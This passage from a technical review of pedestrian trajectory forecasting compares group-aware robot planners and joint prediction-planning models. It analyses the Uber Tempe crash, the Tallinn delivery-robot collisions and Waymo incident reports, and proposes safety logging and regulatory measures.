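| Group-aware | 951 | 40 | 86 | 8.8–10.2 s |

The group-aware robot drove through groups 88% less often than SARL and took 7% to 17% longer. It also had fewer collisions (40 versus 56), but that difference could be due to chance. SocialNCE intruded on groups half as often as SARL but had almost four times as many collisions, so fewer intrusions don't necessarily mean a safer robot.

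Katyal's team rewarded their robot for avoiding the same events they later counted, so the size of the reduction is not surprising. The more useful finding is that avoiding them added so little time. However, the simulated arena was open, and the team points out that a robot may have no way around a group in a narrow corridor. They also ran the program on a real four-legged robot, but only as a demonstration, at half speed and with a motion-capture system supplying everyone's position.

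Wang and colleagues do use forecasts. Their program groups people who are close together and moving similarly, draws a shape around each group's personal space, and predicts how the shape will move. A trained network's predictions overlapped with the real shapes by 87% to 92% on average, depending on the scene. Moving the last shape at a constant velocity gave 84% to 90%.

The group-based planner was tested by adding a simulated robot to the ETH and UCY scenes. Compared with robots whose planners used Social GAN or constant velocity for each individual, its robot stayed farther from people in most scenes and tended to enter group spaces less often, but took longer paths. It also ran out of time more often when it had to cross a stream of recorded people, who couldn't react to it. In one example, it turned back when two groups merged in front of it, while the robot with Social GAN cut in front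 of two people and left through a narrow gap. With simulated people who could react, the group-based planner had a high success rate.

Much of the benefit may come from grouping rather than forecasting. Even without a forecast, the planner kept farther from people when it treated them as groups rather than as individuals. A group's shape is larger than the people in it, so some extra distance is expected. A comparison with a planner that kept farther from each individual would have shown how much the grouping itself contributes.

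There is no agreed way to count intrusions into groups, either for robots or for predictors. *TAGA* (2025), which also steers a robot around groups, criticises earlier work for ending a trial at the first intrusion as if it were a collision. It instead measures the share of time steps that the robot spends inside the polygon around a group. This suits its simulated groups of three or four but, like the polygon measure of cohesion, it fails for pairs, because a robot could drive between the two people and still get a perfect score.

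There is little evidence of what people think about how robots move around groups. In *Following Social Groups* (2019), a robot joins a group that is already going its way instead of heading straight for its goal. In a simulated crowd, over 90% of participants judged the robot unsafe when it ignored groups, compared with under 40% when it followed one. The participants in Stratton's study shared a room with the robot, but they worked separately and weren't allowed to talk, so their ratings are weak evidence of how a couple would feel if a robot drove between them.

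### Predicting and planning in one model

Some recent systems predict people's paths and plan the machine's own path in a single network, which saves computing time on a small robot. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* finds that the two tasks compete for the network's weights. The 10% of weights that change most in training for each task overlap by 8%, and the top 50% overlap by 39%. These overlaps are not far above the 5% and 33% expected from random selections of those sizes. Better evidence of a conflict is that improving one task soon stops helping when the network has to do both. The paper's method trains separate weights for each task and then combines only the most important ones.

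In *DeepUrban*, Selzer and Flohr (2026) tested a system that forecasts how the road users around a car will move and passes the forecasts to a planner. They used drone recordings of busy junctions, including one in Munich next to a pedestrian area. The pedestrian forecasts there had an ADE of 0.25 m over 4 s, with one forecast per pedestrian. In one scene the forecasts were precise, but the planned path left the road because the planner automatically took the first lane on its list of options at the junction, so a better predictor would not have helped.

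Both papers test their plans against recordings of people, whose movements don't change when the car or robot comes too close. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) instead trains models in a simulation that responds to the models' actions. It reports collisions and distance errors every half second for six seconds to show how small deviations build up when a vehicle acts on its own output.

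## Checking safety in service: accidents, standards and monitoring

Closed-loop experiments with real people are short and small, but robots and driverless cars meet pedestrians on ordinary streets every day. A bad forecast there can lead to an accident. So can a missed detection, a misread traffic light or late braking, and public accounts rarely give enough detail to identify the cause.

An accident reasonably counts as a prediction failure if the machine detected the person in time, forecast the wrong path, and could have avoided the collision with a correct forecast. The best-documented example is a 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona.

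### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The automated driving system was in control, with one human operator on board to step in if necessary. Uber gave the car's recordings to the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, whose report therefore lists what the system predicted at each moment:

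| Time before impact | How the system classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along that lane and nowhere in turn |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
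| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the past positions, which left it with a single position and no speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the system went back to predicting movement along the lane. Until 1.2 s before impact, it never predicted that the pedestrian would keep walking across the road.

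The constant-velocity rule, which needs only two positions, would probably have done better. The lanes were 4.1 m wide, and someone walking at 1.3 m/s covers about 5 m in 3.9 s. If she was walking steadily, repeating her last movement would have put her in or very near the car's lane.

News reports focused on a different fault. Streetsblog USA (2019) quoted the investigators' statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the full report, the system assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their speed that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian in the recorded data.

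A correct forecast would have left plenty of time. To stop within a distance $d$ from a speed $v$, a car has to slow down by $v^2/(2d)$. At 3.9 s before impact, the car was 74 m away and moving at 20 m/s, so it needed to brake at

$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 74} = 2.7 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The system was allowed to brake at up to 7 m/s². At 2.5 s before impact, it would have needed about 4 m/s², judging by the recorded speeds. At 1.2 s, when it first predicted the collision, it needed over 8 m/s².

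Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and the system wasn't designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it began to slow gradually and sounded an alert 0.2 s before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the crash. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor oversight of operators.

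The crash was therefore partly a prediction failure. The forecast was wrong partly because the classification was unstable, but people had designed the braking rules and supervision that could have compensated for it. After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it keeps an object's past positions when its classification changes, and brakes as hard as its limit allows even when it can't avoid a collision.

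The standard tests would not have revealed the fault, because the ETH and UCY recordings already mark every person as a pedestrian and include eight past positions for each. Even the test by Liu and colleagues, which uses a real robot's tracking errors, leaves out people with fewer than three usable positions, so it would exclude someone whose history the system had just deleted.

### The Tallinn delivery robot

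A similar-sounding accident in Estonia had a different cause. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light, and a city bus collided with it. Two days later, the Estonian public broadcaster ERR reported several injuries (Loštšin, 2026, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*). According to Daily Baltic's summary of ERR's coverage, *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), the driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell. The municipal transport company put the number of injured at up to nine.

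The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, attributed the accident to a misread signal. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports that its head of operations blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, adds that Starship also mentioned the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. A board member of the transport company said the police still had to establish what happened.

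If Starship is right, a perfect pedestrian predictor would not have prevented the accident, because the robot's mistake was about the light, not about where anyone would walk. The injured people were also standing inside a bus, and a pedestrian predictor doesn't forecast how bus passengers move.

Predicting the bus's movement might have helped, because a robot that expects a bus to reach the crossing at the same time as it does can wait even if it mistakes the light for green. Starship's explanation covers the signal but not what the robot predicted about traffic, so it isn't clear whether this second safeguard was missing or failed.

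An earlier collision in Tallinn is harder to classify. In April 2020, a delivery robot ran into the right wheel of a bus that was turning at a junction, and nobody was hurt. The robot may have failed to detect the bus, or it may have detected the bus but predicted that it would go straight, and it is impossible to tell which without the robot's recordings.

### Investigations and crash reports in 2025 and 2026

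The latest US investigation of driverless cars also concerns a signal, the flashing red lights and extended stop arms of stopped school buses. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles after the company's cars had driven past such buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, but most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

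Drivers have to stop for a school bus whatever the children around it seem about to do, so better pedestrian forecasts are no substitute for obeying this rule.

Reports of injured pedestrians and cyclists need careful reading too. In three cases from the summer of 2026, another car hit someone first and a Waymo car was then involved:

- In Miami Beach in July, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a Waymo car that had already stopped (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report).
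- In Los Angeles, also in July, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and then hit a Waymo car, as The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes.
- In Dallas in August, a car hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo car in the opposite lane and died. The account comes from the police, in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

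A count of people hurt in crashes that involved a Waymo car would include all three, although nothing in these accounts suggests that the car made a bad forecast. Three cases can't show how often driverless cars are at fault, but they do show that readers can learn little about prediction from a total unless someone has read the individual reports.

Evidence about delivery robots and pedestrians is thinner. Wilkins mentions a lawsuit in Arizona by a 73-year-old woman who alleges that a Starship robot pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If so, a forecasting error could explain at most the first contact, since a robot doesn't need a forecast to stop for somebody lying in front of it. Delivery robots have also crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago and Valence, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus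 Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026). Those crashes were not prediction failures, since the shelters were stationary.

How a machine treated people walking together was not the central issue in any of these cases. This is only weak evidence that machines handle groups well, because the people who write crash reports have no reason to record who was with whom.

### What accident records leave out

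Most of the harm that poor forecasts cause near groups doesn't involve an accident. If a robot drives toward a couple because its forecast showed a gap between them, they will usually step apart, so nobody is hurt and there is nothing to report.

Two driverless buses began running in Tallinn in 2017. ERR's *GALLERY*, a report on the first three days, noted that police knew of no incident that had required them to intervene. But *'No major incidents' as driverless buses launch in Estonia* reported that an ERR photographer saw one of the buses drive through a red light at a pedestrian crossing, and that a witness saw one fail to give way to a police car with its lights flashing. The headline is accurate if only collisions count as major incidents.

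Formal reporting has the same bias. Waymo reported the Miami Beach crash because the cyclist went to hospital, even though its car was stationary. A driverless car that forces a pedestrian to jump back onto the kerb causes no crash or injury, but that event is far better evidence of how good the car's forecasts are.

The unrecorded events could be common. Suppose that 100 delivery robots each meet 200 pairs of pedestrians a day, and that in 1% of these encounters somebody has to step off the pavement. That would happen 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year, and the accident count could still be zero. Some of the people affected may be wheelchair users or have poor balance, and for them stepping aside is difficult or impossible.

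Accident counts also don't show how many people the machines passed. Ten collisions a year could be a good record or a terrible one, depending on whether the machines passed ten million people or ten thousand. Calculating a collision rate for groups would require knowing how many groups the machines met, which the crash reports don't include.

### What standards and regulators ask for

US federal rules mostly require evidence after a crash. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, including those in which someone goes to hospital. Waymo's account of the Miami Beach crash describes how each road user moved and confirms that the automated system was in control. It doesn't include the car's predictions, so a reader could not use it to identify a prediction failure.

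After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests automated vehicles on public roads, and evaluate these assessments. At the time, companies submitted them voluntarily. The board also recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and to submit a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators. None of the board's six recommendations includes a measure of forecast accuracy, even though its timeline of the crash shows how much the forecasts mattered.

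UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires the developer to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument has to cover prediction, among other functions. The standard also requires indicators that show during use whether the argument still holds. But the developer chooses the measures and limits, and the standard sets no maximum ADE or FDE.

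ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as robots that fetch things in a home or carry people. Under its 2014 edition, the manufacturer starts from a list of hazards and reduces each one, for example by limiting the robot's speed and force or by making it stop safely. A robot that is slow, light and quick to stop can be fairly safe even if it predicts pedestrians' movements poorly. This approach is better at preventing injuries than rude behaviour, since a robot can still drive between two friends at a safe speed. It is also unclear whether a delivery robot on a public pavement counts as a personal care robot.

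A legal limit on ADE would not ensure safety, because a small error can still be dangerous and a company could meet the limit by including thousands of easy walks in its test data. But without any required numbers, each company can choose the measure that makes its product look best. A regulator could instead ask companies to report how often forecast errors lead to a wrong action, using published definitions and giving separate figures for groups, children and wheelchair users. It could also ask for a test in which the system loses a person's past positions partway through an encounter.

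### What an operator could record

Much of the missing evidence is in data that the machines already process every day. The table lists four things that the operator of a delivery robot could log. The limits are only examples for a robot moving at walking pace, and a car would need different ones.

| Event | When to record it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large forecast error | Someone is in the robot's planned path, and no sample from 2 s earlier put them there | People whom the sensors never detected |
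| Hard braking near people | The robot slows by more than 2 m/s² within 3 m of a person | Cases in which it should have braked and didn't |
| Intrusion on a group | The robot crosses the line between two people who had been walking together | Groups who were in view too briefly to identify |
| Complaint | Anyone reports a problem, with a time and place | People who are annoyed but don't know whom to tell |

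Forecast errors are the easiest to collect because nobody has to label anything. Within 4.8 s of making a forecast, the robot has usually observed where the person went. The log should keep all 20 samples from each forecast so that the operator can check how often each predicted outcome happens. Suppose that in each of 400 encounters, 5 of the 20 samples showed a walker going between the two members of a pair. About 100 of those walkers should do so, with a standard error of about 9. If 130 do, the predictor is underestimating how often this happens.

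The log has to catch errors even when the system has the kind of fault that occurred in Tempe. That system treated the woman as a new object whenever her class changed. A program that compares each object's position with the earlier forecast for that object would then have had nothing to compare, and might have recorded no error. The table's first trigger therefore depends on the place rather than the object, and applies whenever someone is somewhere that the robot predicted would be empty.

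The log also needs to include the robot's plan and movements, because if the robot cut in front of someone and made them stop, a prediction error doesn't necessarily mean the predictor is flawed.

An operator judged on the number of hard stops can lower it by making the robot brake less readily, and Uber's one-second pause shows how dangerous that can be. The number is more useful alongside a count of how often the robot came within, say, 0.3 m of somebody without slowing down. Stops with nobody in the way also belong in the log, because these false alarms tempt engineers to suppress braking.

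The operator can identify groups using the whole log up to the moment the people leave the robot's view. The log could also record whether they changed course. A robot's position errors can exceed the 8 cm or so that undisturbed lone walkers stray, so only a large sidestep, perhaps half a metre, would stand out reliably. If lone walkers sidestep this far in 2% of encounters with other pedestrians and in 20% of encounters with the robot, they are making avoidance moves that the robot should be making.

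Complaints cover problems that position data can't show, such as fear, or a robot blocking a dropped kerb while a wheelchair user waits. They are most useful when the operator can match them to a recording. In a dispute like the one in Arizona, the recording could show whether the robot kept moving after the first contact.

The operator shouldn't be the only one with access to the log. In Tallinn, the transport company said the robot left the scene before the police arrived, while Starship said its data showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the data. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe forecasts only because the car had stored them and Uber handed them over. Keeping positions rather than video, and deleting uneventful encounters after a few weeks, would limit how much the log reveals about passers-by.

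Recording also has to continue after a repair. Starship routed its robots away from the junction during its investigation, which removed the immediate danger there but didn't show whether they can read similar signals elsewhere. The Waymo query exists because incidents continued after a software fix. Someone has to review the recordings, too. Uber could review how its operators behaved during test drives, but the NTSB found that it rarely did.
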